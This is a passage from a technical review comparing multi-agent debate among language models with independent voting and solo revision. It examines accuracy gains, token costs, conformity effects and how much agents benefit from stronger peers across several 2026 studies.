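| What accompanied the wrong answer | GPT-4o adopted it | DeepSeek-V4-Flash adopted it | Qwen3-Plus adopted it |
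|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% | 20% | 23% |
| A claim that it is correct | 65% | 24% | 38% |
| Generic text in its favour | 78% | 12% | 36% |
| A plausible wrong argument | 87% | 37% | 54% |

The levels are high partly because Hao and colleagues selected questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, and because in about half the cases the receiver had not given the right answer earlier. The differences between rows are more informative. A specific wrong argument was the most persuasive text for every model, so the models do respond to content. GPT-4o also responded to text without content, while such text made DeepSeek-V4-Flash more sceptical. In another version of the test, with different texts, the generic passage added only two points for GPT-4o, so its response to such text depends on the wording.

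Models may also keep their answers when a question has no correct answer. Qian found that GPT-5.6 models and two open-weight models ended debates on 50 opinion questions with their original option in more than 90% of comparisons.

### Teams of ten, with and without peers

*The Cost of Consensus* extends the comparison to larger teams and a further round of revision. Bertalanič and Fortuna formed teams of ten copies of one model with seven or eight billion weights. Each copy answered and then revised its answer twice before the team voted. In the debate condition, each copy read the answers and shortened reasoning of all nine others before each revision. In a second condition, the copies revised alone, using a prompt with the same structure. In a third, they read reasoning that peers had written about other problems, to test whether a longer prompt has an effect regardless of its content.

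The multiple-choice test, MMLU-Hard, has 100 questions on college physics, college mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and accounting. GSM-Hard consists of maths word problems with unusually large numbers and no answer options. Bertalanič and Fortuna used 1,017 of these problems for Qwen2.5-7B and 100 for the other two models.

| Test and model | One agent, one answer | Debate | Revising alone | Unrelated reasoning | Tokens: debate ÷ revising alone |
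|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% | 2.8 |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% | 2.2 |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% | 2.7 |
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% | 3.4 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% | 2.2 |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% | 3.3 |

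Debate beat a single answer in four of the six rows, by as much as 33 points on GSM-Hard. But the teams that revised alone did better than the debating teams in every row, using less than half the tokens. Teams that saw reasoning about unrelated problems even did better than teams that saw relevant reasoning in five rows. The unrelated reasoning may have helped a little by showing useful techniques, as Bertalanič and Fortuna acknowledge, but a copy could not have learned from it which option to choose.

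Part of the gain from revising probably comes from the first prompt, which limited the copies to concise responses of at most four lines. A single Qwen2.5-7B agent prompted to work carefully and verify its answer scored 66.7% on MMLU-Hard, the same as ten copies that revised alone. It used 619 tokens per question, compared with 17,401 for the debating team.

The evidence against debate on MMLU-Hard is weaker than the reported p-values suggest. For Qwen2.5-7B, revising alone beat debate by six points (p < 0.001), but the test seems to treat three runs on the same 100 questions as 300 separate questions. When Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the temperature from 0.4 to 0.7, the lead disappeared, with debate scoring 61.7% and revising alone 60.0%. The copies also received at most about 140 tokens of each peer's reasoning, roughly a quarter of the average message length in Li and colleagues' MedQA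 test. Cutting the reasoning that short may remove the step that makes a sound argument convincing.

A limit of 350 tokens per response also kept Ministral-3-8B from stating an answer in 82% of its final debate responses on MMLU-Hard, and debate scored 26 points lower than revising alone. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens reduced the gap to 3 points.

Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute part of the poor result to the vote, because in some teams wrong copies became right at a higher rate than right copies became wrong. For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Hard, the rates were 18.9% and 12.9%. But those rates don't imply that individual copies improved, because the number of copies that change also depends on how many were right or wrong to begin with. By the threshold formula, corrections and losses balance at an accuracy of 18.9/(18.9 + 12.9), or about 59%. The copies' average accuracy after debate was 60%,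 so corrections and losses roughly cancelled out, leaving no individual gain for the vote to reduce.

Debate made the copies' answers more alike. On MMLU-Hard, an average of 90% of the Qwen2.5-7B copies agreed on the most common answer after debate, compared with 82% after revising alone. The copies that revised alone gave more varied answers, and at least one copy was right on 88% of questions, compared with 74% after debate.

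Exchange did better with a model trained to reason at length. Bertalanič and Fortuna ran the same procedure on 100 questions per test with Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode. On MMLU-Hard, one agent scored 85%, a vote over the ten first answers 86%, revising alone 87% and debate 90%. The agents changed few answers, but in the first revision 3.3% of all answers went from wrong to right and only 0.6% from right to wrong. On GSM-Hard, debate scored 72%, a point below the vote and 1.6 points below revising alone.

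Most leading models now reason at length before answering, so this check may be more relevant to them than the main experiment. However, it is much smaller. Debate beat revising alone on MMLU-Hard by three questions out of 100, which could easily be luck, and it used 1.6 times as many tokens.

### When a receiver settles on its new answer

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that reads another's argument works through the question again before deciding, as advocates of exchange hope. They ran debates among three copies of the same model (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B) and had the same models revise alone for the same number of rounds. The 2,400 questions cover knowledge, moral judgement and whether to answer risky requests. They left questions with numerical answers out of this test because their method needs a list of options.

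Batra and colleagues first selected the responses in which a copy had changed its answer. They then cut off the copy's written reasoning at a chosen point and added the words that introduce a final answer. The option letter to which the model assigned the highest probability at that position was the answer it would have given if it had to stop there. They checked whether this letter matched the copy's eventual new answer. When they cut off all of the reasoning, the copy had read its peers' responses but written nothing of its own.

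| Model | After reading peers: new answer already the most probable | Revising alone: new answer already the most probable |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In about half to two-thirds of the changes after debate, then, the receiver already favoured the new answer before it wrote any reasoning. A transcript in which the receiver appears to check the peer's argument and discover its own mistake is therefore weak evidence that it found the mistake by working through the problem.

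The model could have formed its early preference by recognising a sound argument rather than by copying blindly, since a model also computes while it reads. Batra and colleagues found that the content of the message mattered. They measured the ratio of the probability of the peer's option to that of the receiver's previous option. For Qwen3.5-9B, the peers' answers without reasoning multiplied this ratio by about 1.8 on average, and their reasoning without the final-answer line multiplied it by about 3.7. The reasoning may still have revealed the answer earlier in the text, so it is unclear how much of its effect came from the argument.

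The gap between the two columns may also exaggerate the difference in timing. When Batra and colleagues inserted neutral filler before the forced answer for Qwen3.5-9B, the gap stayed at 47 points. When they inserted reasoning about a different question, it shrank to 5 points, mostly because the rate for copies revising alone rose from 22% to 48%, while the rate after debate fell from 65% to 53%. One explanation is that a model forced to answer immediately tends to repeat its last answer, and that any intervening reasoning weakens that tendency. If so, many of the copies revising alone were also leaning towards a new answer before they had reasoned about the question. Many of the questions also have only two options, which makes a match easier because a changed answer can only be the other option.

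A text's influence also depends on who appears to have written it. When Batra and colleagues relabelled a peer's response as the receiver's own previous response, without changing its wording, the ratio moved in that response's favour by a factor of two to four, depending on the model. Moving the text to another place in the prompt had almost no effect. Describing a peer as having a record of good answers made it more persuasive than describing it as a professor, and a professor with a poor record was less persuasive than a peer with no description. The way a prompt introduces the participants can therefore change the outcome of an exchange between models, even if their arguments are the same.

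Across the three models, debate raised the group's accuracy 0.5 to 1.2 points above the vote over first answers, though the smallest gain is within the margin of error. Unanimous wrong answers were 3 to 7 points more common after debate than after the copies revised alone. When two copies started with one answer and the third with another, and debate ended in agreement, they settled on the original majority's answer in 73% to 83% of cases. On questions the copies had initially disputed, their errors after twelve rounds of debate were so strongly correlated that three copies were equivalent to 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.7 to 2.1 when they revised alone.

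## Comparisons with independent answers at equal cost

The extra computing used for an exchange could instead generate more independent answers for a vote. An exchange could correct more answers than it makes wrong and still be less accurate than that vote, so the second-attempt control doesn't show whether an exchange is a good use of the extra computing.

### What a small debate costs

Suppose three copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and then answer again. The question is 200 tokens long and each answer is 300. The copies generate six answers, which total 1,800 tokens. They also read the question once for each answer, which adds 1,200 tokens, and in the second round each copy reads the other two copies' answers, which adds 1,800. The debate uses 4,800 tokens in total, while one independent answer uses 500.

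How many independent answers the debate is worth depends on the resource.

| Resource | One independent answer | Small debate | Independent answers at equal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Generated tokens | 300 | 1,800 | 6 |
| Total tokens | 500 | 4,800 | 9.6 |
| Price, if reading a token costs a fifth as much as generating one | 340 | 2,400 | 7.1 |

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a general formula for total tokens. If *K* agents answer in *T* rounds, counting the first answers as a round, and each agent reads only its peers' latest answers, the debate costs as much as

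*KT* + (*T* − 1)*K*(*K* − 1)*r*

independent answers, where *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in a single call. In the example *r* is 0.6, so the debate costs 6 + 6*r* = 9.6 answers. If the copies also keep their own first answers in view, the cost rises to 6 + 9*r*, or 11.4. Five agents with three rounds cost 15 + 40*r*, or 39 answers, and if every earlier message stays in the prompt they cost 60. A vote over five answers, one for each agent, would use about an eighth of the tokens of the cheaper version.

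Which resource to hold equal depends on the purpose of the comparison. A model reads text much faster than it writes it, because it can process all the tokens of a prompt together, so total tokens can overstate the running time of a debate. But the second round of a debate has to wait for the first, while all the answers in a vote can be generated at once.

A comparison can be informative even when the vote and the debate use different amounts of computation. If the vote uses no more computation than the debate and is at least as accurate, the debate has no advantage at that amount. To show that the debate has an advantage, researchers have to give the vote at least as much computation and still find the debate more accurate.

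### Three calls against one

Comparisons that ignore differences in compute are still common. In *Are Two Minds Better Than One?*, Stănescu, Chiper and colleagues (2026) compared a single call to GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o with two arrangements that take three calls each. In the debate arrangement, one copy plans a solution, another looks for flaws and attempts the solution itself, and a third judges the two. In the consensus arrangement, a researcher and a verifier both answer, and a third copy combines their answers. No copy revises its answer after reading another's, so neither arrangement is a two-way exchange.

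The test had 30 tasks, half of them math or logic problems and half fact checks. Solo answering got 64.9% right with 222 tokens per task, debate 78.3% with 767 tokens, and consensus 71.6% with 679. Out of 60 answers across both models, debate got eight more right than solo answering, and consensus got four more.

Stănescu and colleagues attribute their result to the division into roles and the exposure of disagreements. Their design can't separate these effects from the effect of pooling answers, because they did not run a vote over three solo answers, which would have used about 666 tokens. The prompts also differed, since the roles required numbered steps, checks or lists of flaws, while the solo prompt contained only the task.

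The reported accuracy per 100 tokens is 29.2 for solo answering and 10.2 for debate. But this ratio favours methods that use few tokens, almost regardless of their accuracy. A method that used twice as many tokens as solo answering and got every task right would score only 22.5.

### Votes over five and nine answers

Choi and colleagues compared debate with a vote on the debaters' first answers. Since the debate starts with those answers, the vote always takes less compute. Each debate used five copies of either Qwen2.5-7B or Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows the average of the two models' scores. Debate scores are from after two rounds in which every copy read all the others' responses.

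| Test | Single answer | Vote over five first answers | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 77.3% | 94.0% | 79.0% |
| GSM8K | 80.5% | 90.7% | 84.0% |
| MMLU, professional medicine | 76.5% | 80.7% | 79.6% |
| MMLU, formal logic | 43.5% | 52.8% | 54.0% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 70.7% | 74.8% | 74.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 74.6% | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| HH-RLHF (choosing the better of two replies) | 46.1% | 49.2% | 51.0% |

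Across the 14 combinations of model and test, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi calculates average accuracies of 67.0% for a single answer, 74.7% for the vote and 71.5% for debate. Debate scores 4.5 points higher than a single answer but 3.1 points lower than the vote, which uses less compute.

All of that deficit comes from the two mathematical tests, which have no answer options. On the other five, a single answer averages 62.3%, the vote 67.6% and debate 67.5%. Debate is 1.3 points ahead of the vote with Qwen and 1.4 points behind it with Llama. The vote may do better on the mathematical tests because wrong answers to an arithmetic problem can be any number and rarely coincide, so the right answer can win with little support, whereas wrong answers to multiple-choice questions collect on a few options. On multiple-choice questions, then, the extra rounds of debate gave no average gain over the vote,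 but these results don't show that debate is worse.

Average accuracy over all seven tests fell from 71.5% after two rounds of debate to 69.1% after five. When one central agent combined the responses, accuracy after two rounds was 63.2%, lower than for a single answer.

Choi and colleagues also tried to steer the debate. In one version, each copy of Qwen had a 30% chance of adopting the previous round's majority answer. This raised the average from about 73.5% to 76.3%, still slightly below the vote's 76.9%. In another version, any copy that gave the right answer kept it in all later rounds, and accuracy reached 82.9% after five rounds. That version needs the answer key, so it only shows how much debate could improve accuracy if no copy ever abandoned a right answer.

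In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) tested 23 open-weight models from eleven families, with 0.6 to 109 billion weights. Three copies of a model each answered in three rounds, giving nine answers in total. The control was a vote over nine independent answers from the same model. Each test had 100 questions.

| Test | Solo | Debate | Vote over nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
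| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |

Debate is 3.3 to 6.6 points more accurate than solo answering on the first three tests, and there was little room for improvement on the fourth. It is never detectably more accurate than the vote, and on CommonsenseQA it is 2.3 points less accurate (p = 0.011). Debate and the vote generate almost the same number of tokens, but debate uses 3.4 times as many in total because the copies reread each other's answers, and it takes 1.6 times as long to run.

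The exchange did correct mistakes. In the transcripts, copies changed their answers from wrong to right in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. In a separate test with ten teams of different models, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% with the first exchange and then stayed flat. A debate can thus improve on its first answers without beating the vote, because adding six independent answers to a three-answer vote improves it by about as much.

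Ferreira and colleagues also compared debate with voting at equal cost for mixed teams. Eighty teams of three different models averaged 88.4% accuracy after debate, while votes over nine answers from the same three models averaged 89.4%. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.5 to 1.6 points in favour of the vote.

Ferreira and colleagues also found an error that, if unnoticed, could make an exchange of reasoning look harmful in other comparisons. Models that reason at length can fill the context window, the maximum number of tokens the software lets them handle at once. Late in a debate, such models had no room left to write and returned empty answers, which the scoring program marked as wrong. In one set of comparisons, debate initially trailed the vote by 1.84 points. When they reran the affected cases with a larger window, the gap shrank to 0.06 points.

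### An audit of nine studies

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi collected 516 multi-agent configurations from nine published studies to see how often the choice of baseline decides the outcome. Five of the studies compare their systems with both a single greedy answer, generated by always picking the most likely token, and a sampled baseline, usually a vote. These five studies provided 318 pairs of comparisons.

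The multi-agent system beat the greedy answer in 123 of the 318 pairs, but in 53 of those 123 it did not beat the sampled baseline. Only about 15 of those 53 leads over the greedy answer were larger than chance variation would explain.

All nine studies compare multi-agent systems with a baseline stronger than a single answer. In eight of them, the average difference favours the baseline. Across the 474 comparisons in those eight, multi-agent systems score 4.2 points lower on average and do not score higher in 74% of cases. Against baselines with a matched resource, the deficit is only 1.2 points, but that figure comes from two studies.

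We can't infer from these percentages how often exchange works in general. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi did not select the studies at random, and he chose the first five without a search protocol. Six of the nine are sceptical audits, which probably biases the sample against multi-agent systems, and one paper supplies 180 of the 516 configurations. The systems include programming teams and planners that delegate subtasks, which have little in common with two models comparing answers to an exam question. Results also vary so much between studies that, under his statistical model, a positive average in a tenth study is still possible.

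### Debate and voting on MMLU-Pro

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi then ran his own comparison on 250 MMLU-Pro questions with Llama-3.1-8B. He drew 16 independent answers to each question, measured the accuracy of votes over 1 to 16 of them, and fitted a curve of accuracy against total tokens. This let him compare any method with a vote that used the same number of tokens.

Five copies debating for three rounds scored 56.7% and used 19,571 tokens per question, about as many as 22 independent answers. Voting over independent answers scored 58.1% with 16 answers and 13,982 tokens, where the voting curve originally ended. Debate scored 1.5 points lower, based on unrounded scores, with a 95% interval from 6.5 points lower to 3.5 points higher. Later extending the curve to 24 answers increased the gap to 2.6 points. A large advantage for debate is therefore unlikely, at least for this model, but a small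 one is still possible.

Most of the tokens used in the exchange seem to have done little to improve accuracy. Stopping after the first round and letting the same five copies vote would have used 78% fewer tokens and lowered accuracy by an estimated 0.8 points, though the interval for that difference easily includes zero. When the copies read messages about other questions instead, they scored 55.0%, only 1.7 points below the real debate. Debate also made errors harder to spot, because all five copies agreed on a wrong answer in 16.4% of questions after debate, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers.

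He also tested mixture-of-agents, in which several copies of the model propose answers and another copy reads all the proposals and writes a new answer. This scored 7.2 points below the voting curve, with an interval from 11.8 to 2.8 below. The final copy has to judge the proposals rather than just count them as a vote does, and this small model apparently judged them badly.

### Evidence split between agents

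More independent answers can often replace an exchange when every agent sees the same question, but not when each agent holds facts that the others need. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this with a task adapted from research on human groups, in which five copies of a model choose among four candidates. All five see four criteria that favour the wrong candidate, and each also sees two of six other criteria that together favour the right one.

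| Method | Right answers | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| One copy with all the evidence | 92.5% | 777 |
| Debate, evidence split | 18.2% | 23,604 |
| Vote over five answers, evidence split | 7.7% | 3,965 |
| Vote over 30 answers, evidence split | 1.0% | 23,002 |
| Debate with messages about other tasks | 24.8% | 34,819 |

At almost equal cost, debate beat the 30-answer vote by 17 points. Adding votes made the result worse because most copies chose the same wrong candidate, so a larger sample made that candidate more likely to win.

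Yet debate scored below the 25% expected from blind guessing, and below a debate in which the copies read irrelevant messages. The copies shared all their private criteria, two each, in only 6% of tasks. When a copy and its four peers all named the same wrong candidate, the copy dropped that candidate 4% of the time in the real debate and 63% of the time when the messages were irrelevant. The irrelevant messages probably helped by breaking up a false consensus, since they carried no evidence about the candidates.

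The 92.5% score shows that the model could solve the task once it had the facts. Chu and Shen found the same when they supplied the facts directly. So agents need to communicate when the evidence is split between them, but they may still fail to share the important facts.

### A result in favour of exchange

Only one study in the audit, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026), found an average advantage for multi-agent systems. It also used MMLU-Pro, and tested Llama-3.1-70B on 1,000 questions. The study varied the number of agents, rounds and answers, and allowed each method up to about 20 times the compute of a single answer.

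A single chain of thought scored 64.3%, and self-refinement, in which a single model criticises and revises its own answer, scored lower. The best vote, with ten answers, reached 68.7%. The best debate, with four copies and two rounds, reached 70.0%, 1.3 points above the vote. The best mixture-of-agents reached 71.4%, 2.7 points above the vote, and used 16 responses. Five copies proposed answers and revised them in two further layers after reading all the proposals, and a final copy wrote the answer.

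| | Sajjadi Mohammadabadi | Wunderlich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-70B, stored with four bits per weight |
| Questions | 250 | 1,000 |
| Debate | Five copies, three rounds, fixed in advance | Four copies, two rounds, the best of about 12 settings |
| Independent answers | Voting curve read at the cost of the debate | Best vote in the tested range |
| Measure of cost | Total tokens counted | Run time estimated from a formula |
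| Debate minus vote | −1.5 points | +1.3 points |
| Mixture-of-agents minus vote | −7.2 points | +2.7 points |

The two debate results don't conflict, because +1.3 lies well inside the interval from −6.5 to +3.5. Wunderlich and colleagues' lead is also uncertain, since it is 13 questions out of 1,000 and each score has a margin of error of about three points. A paired comparison would be more precise because all the methods answered the same questions, but Wunderlich and colleagues don't report one. If debate and the vote differed in correctness on 15% of questions, the standard error of their difference would be about 1.2 points. Chance could then easily produce a lead of 1.3 points, but would be less likely to produce one of 2.7.

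Comparing each method at its best setting tends to favour methods with more settings tried, because the highest of many noisy scores usually overstates that setting's true accuracy. Wunderlich and colleagues tried about 12 settings of debate and 15 of mixture-of-agents, but only about seven of voting and self-refinement combined. A fairer test would choose the settings on one set of questions and compare them on another. However, neighbouring settings gave similar results and a second benchmark showed much the same pattern, which supports their comparison.

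The formula estimates time from the calculations and from moving the model's weights through the hardware, so reading a token takes less time than writing one. If total tokens are counted instead, a debate of four copies and two rounds uses the same number of tokens as 8 + 12*r* independent answers, where *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in a call. That is more than ten answers whenever *r* is above a sixth. Giving voting more tokens would not have closed the gap, because voting had stopped improving by ten answers and a vote over 20 was no better.

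The results for mixture-of-agents do conflict. A larger model may be better at judging proposals, which would help a mixture more than a vote. But size can't be the whole explanation, because two of the three mixture settings that Wunderlich and colleagues recommend were also among the most accurate for their cost with their 8B model. Their mixtures had up to four layers, while Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's had two. They also made the model choose one of the listed options at the end, while he counted responses without a readable answer as wrong. An experiment that changed one factor at a time could show which of them matters.

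Another test supports the finding that reading good reasoning can help a weak model. When the 8B model wrote the final answer from the 70B model's proposals, it scored 69.6%. With the roles reversed, the 70B model scored only 52.9%, so almost all of the accuracy came from the proposals.

### Reading takes up room for reasoning

Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) point out in *Think More or Read More?* that experiments also differ in whether agents have to fit their reading and reasoning into one limited window. If a window holds 2,000 tokens and the question and the peers' messages take up 1,200, the agent has only 800 left for its own reasoning, while an agent that answers independently has nearly the whole window. Wunderlich and colleagues gave each agent its own context, so reading a peer's messages did not reduce its room for reasoning in this way.

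Nguyen and colleagues used five models with 3 to 12 billion parameters to compare voting with debate on two mathematical and two multiple-choice tests. Voting was at least as accurate as debate in 93% of 980 combinations of window and group size. Voting was significantly better in 57% of the combinations and debate was significantly better in 0.5%, while the remaining 42.5% showed no clear difference.

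Those percentages depend heavily on how many small windows the tests include. With 1,200 tokens, the vote led by 42 points on average, mostly because debating agents had almost no space left to answer. Its lead fell below one point at 6,000 tokens, and for one model on GSM8K it was indistinguishable from zero up to 32,000. The experiment is good evidence that debate is a poor choice when space is short, but it suggests that the two methods perform about equally when space is ample.

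Tran and Kiela capped thinking tokens, the tokens that a model uses for intermediate reasoning, and did not count prompts or final answers. A single agent could use the whole allowance. In debate, two agents shared it to answer and criticise each other, and another agent then gave the final answer. In the third arrangement, several agents shared the allowance and answered independently, and a judge picked one answer. A judge replaced the vote because the questions have no answer options. Answering them requires finding a chain of facts, such as a company's founder and then the founder's birthplace.

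The averages cover two sets of questions and four models, two open-weight ones and two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5.

| Total thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Debate | Independent answers and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

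Debate beats the single agent only at a limit of 100 tokens, where the models barely reason. It is three points behind at 1,000 tokens and less than one point behind at 5,000 or more. Debate beats independent answers with a judge at every limit up to 5,000, so the study supports one long attempt more than independent answers.

These budgets were small compared with the tens of thousands of thinking tokens that some current models write per response. Dividing 1,000 tokens among several agents may leave each with too few to finish an argument, and the gap shrinks as the budget grows. However, the single agent's accuracy barely changed between 2,000 and 10,000 tokens, so a higher limit would probably have made little difference for these models on these questions. Small budgets are a more serious limitation for harder problems and for models that make good use of long reasoning.

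Agents given the same token limit also used different amounts of it. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent typically produced 200 to 300 tokens of visible reasoning, and a chain of agents working in sequence produced about twice as many. Tran and Kiela therefore added a prompt that encouraged the single agent to think longer. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder set of questions, debate led the ordinary single agent by three to five points at every limit from 500 tokens up. Its lead over the single agent prompted to think longer ranged from zero to three points. Part of debate's lead over the ordinary agent evidently came from getting the model to use more of its limit, which a change of prompt can do without a second agent.

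## Experiments on pairing different models

Copies of one model have the same knowledge and tend to make the same mistakes, so different models might help each other more. They could do this through combination or transfer. Suppose a question asks where the founder of a company was born. In combination, one model can name the founder and the other can give that person's birthplace, so together they can reach an answer that neither could reach alone. In transfer, one model can answer the whole question and the other adopts that answer. Transfer makes the weaker model more accurate, but asking the stronger model alone would work as well and use less compute.

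### How much a stronger peer supplies

*Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) tested the two accounts with panels of three. In a mixed panel, two members were copies of one model (the receivers) and the third was a different model (the peer). All three answered separately, then revised four times after reading each other's full responses. For each pairing, a panel of three receiver copies and a panel of three peer copies answered the same questions.

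The gain is the change in the receivers' accuracy after the first exchange, minus the same change in a panel made up only of receiver copies. This removes whatever the receivers would have gained by revising among themselves. The peer's advantage is its first-answer accuracy minus the receivers', each measured in that model's own panel. Nilayam and colleagues also measure the correction rate, which they call "reception".

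The table shows their eleven main pairings on mathematics problems without answer options. Three use GSM8K, and the other eight use 262 hard problems from MATH. The preservation rates are calculated from the reported losses.

| Receivers | Peer | Peer's advantage (points) | Correction rate | Preservation rate | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-7B | −9.7 | 14.7% | 94.2% | +1.0 |
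| Qwen-7B (GSM8K) | Llama-8B | −4.8 | 36.9% | 94.3% | +0.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | GPT-4.1 | −3.5 | 32.5% | 92.5% | −0.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | +3.5 | 83.3% | 75.7% | +4.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-OSS-120B | +4.3 | 83.1% | 65.7% | +4.8 |
| Llama-8B (GSM8K) | Qwen-7B | +4.8 | 78.5% | 15.8% | +3.6 |
| Qwen-7B | Gemma-3-12B | +9.1 | 62.2% | 68.6% | +7.9 |
| Qwen-72B | GPT-OSS-120B | +14.7 | 63.0% | 90.0% | +11.1 |
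| Qwen-7B | GPT-OSS-120B | +21.5 | 60.4% | 68.8% | +16.9 |
| Llama-1B (GSM8K) | Gemma-2B | +23.3 | 17.9% | 58.8% | +5.0 |
| Llama-70B | GPT-OSS-120B | +36.0 | 71.0% | 100.0% | +28.2 |

Receivers gained almost nothing from a weaker peer. With a stronger peer, the gain was roughly the peer's advantage multiplied by the correction rate. Nilayam and colleagues fitted this rule to nine of the pairings, excluding the two in which Qwen-7B was the receiver on the hard problems. The product accounts for 99.5% of the variation in gain, compared with 78% for the advantage alone.

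The fit is partly built in, as Nilayam and colleagues say, so it is less impressive than it looks. If the peer is right wherever the receiver is right, its advantage equals the share of questions that only the peer gets right. Multiplying that share by the correction rate gives the share of questions corrected, which is by definition almost the same as the gain.

The improvement from 78% to 99.5% also depends on one pairing, Llama-1B with Gemma-2B, which ran once on 100 questions. Without that pairing, the peer's advantage alone accounts for 99.3% of the variation. The results are good evidence that the advantage matters, but they barely test whether the correction rate improves the prediction.

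### One receiver with two peers

The two pairings left out of the fit provide a better test, because the receiver and the problems stay the same and only the peer changes. With Gemma-3-12B as the peer, the advantage was 9.1 points and Qwen-7B gained 7.9 points. With GPT-OSS-120B, the advantage was 21.5 points and the gain was 16.9. The rule fitted to the other nine pairings predicted gains of 6.6 and 15.1 points. For each peer, the prediction used the correction rate measured with the other peer. Because the two rates were almost the same, this test again supports the role of the advantage but provides little evidence about reception. Changing the peer also changes the style of argument, which could affect the gain.

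In 1,000 typical cases with Gemma paired with Qwen-7B as the receiver, only Gemma is right at first in 165 and only Qwen-7B in 75. Qwen-7B corrects its answer in 62.2% of the 165, or 103, and abandons its right answer in 31.4% of the 75, or 24. The net gain is 79 right answers, or 7.9 points, which is the whole measured gain. Qwen-7B would have gained 165 − 75 = 90 right answers if it had always copied Gemma, and 165 if it had always recognised the right answer. It did slightly worse than if it had copied blindly, which is consistent with transfer.

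GPT-4.1 gained more from Gemini-2.5-Flash's reasoning than it would have by always copying Gemini's answer. Only Gemini was right at first in 9.2% of cases and only GPT-4.1 in 6.5%, so always copying would have gained 2.7 points. GPT-4.1 instead gained 7.6 points from the first group and lost 1.6 from the second, a net gain of 6.0. The gain in the table is smaller, mainly because the receivers also abandoned some answers that both models had first got right. The receivers must have been able to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to some extent. The exchange combined some of what each model got right, though each answer could still have come entirely from one model.

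The correction and preservation rates add up to at least 125% in eight of the eleven pairings, while Li and colleagues found 103% to 122% for full reasoning between copies of one small model. The totals may differ because, when different models disagree, one may have more relevant knowledge. Copies disagree on questions that their shared model answers inconsistently, so the right answer is probably hard for them to identify.

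Recognising good answers does not help a model much if its peer produces few of them. Nilayam and colleagues also tested models on 300 MuSiQue questions, which have open answers and require linking several facts. Gemma-3-12B received reasoning from Qwen-7B, which was 10.8 points less accurate. Gemma corrected 62.5% of its errors where Qwen was right, but only 10.7% of all questions were such cases. On another 21.8%, Gemma was right and Qwen was wrong, and Gemma abandoned 23.7% of those correct answers. The corrections added 6.7 points and the abandoned answers lost 5.2. The measured gain was 1.2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

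### Mixed panels and their strongest member

Nilayam and colleagues have complete records for five of the mathematics pairings. In all five, the panel's majority in its best round failed to beat the peer's best accuracy in the same panel, although combining models should let a panel beat its strongest member. The comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because the peer was also reading the others and sometimes improved. GPT-4.1, for example, rose from 77.0% to 82.7% as the peer of two Gemini models.

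A better comparison is with three copies of the stronger model. The three panels of closely matched models beat that baseline by 0.6 to 1.1 points, but these figures use the best rounds, picked afterwards, and leads this small could be luck. Mixing lowered accuracy substantially when one model was much stronger than the other. GPT-OSS-120B reached 81.1% with copies of itself, but the majority vote reached only 72.8% when its partners were two copies of Llama-70B. Gemma-2B scored 61.0% on its own, while its panel with two copies of Llama-1B reached 48.0%.

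The panels sometimes reached correct answers that no member had started with. On 1.0% to 2.6% of all questions, the majority was right after the last round although all three members had first answered wrong. More often, on 6.9% to 30% of all questions, the final majority was wrong although at least one member had first answered right. A second attempt may have produced some of the new correct answers anyway, so even the 1.0% to 2.6% probably overstates how often the members succeeded by combining their reasoning.

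In the nine pairings with a stronger peer, including one that paired Qwen-7B with Qwen-72B, the full debate used 41 to 87 times as many tokens as a single answer from the peer. The debate's best majority vote was more accurate than that single answer in only three of the nine pairings.

Other tests of mixed groups mostly gave similar results. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) combined models of seven to eight billion parameters and found that mixed panels only occasionally beat the best panel made of copies of one model. Ferreira and colleagues saw some weak teams beat their best member by ten points or more, but a vote among the same models did at least as well. In *The Cost of Consensus*, mixing models was harmful in six of eight conditions. Teams of Qwen and Llama scored 33.7% on GSM-Hard after debate, 25 points below teams of Qwen alone.

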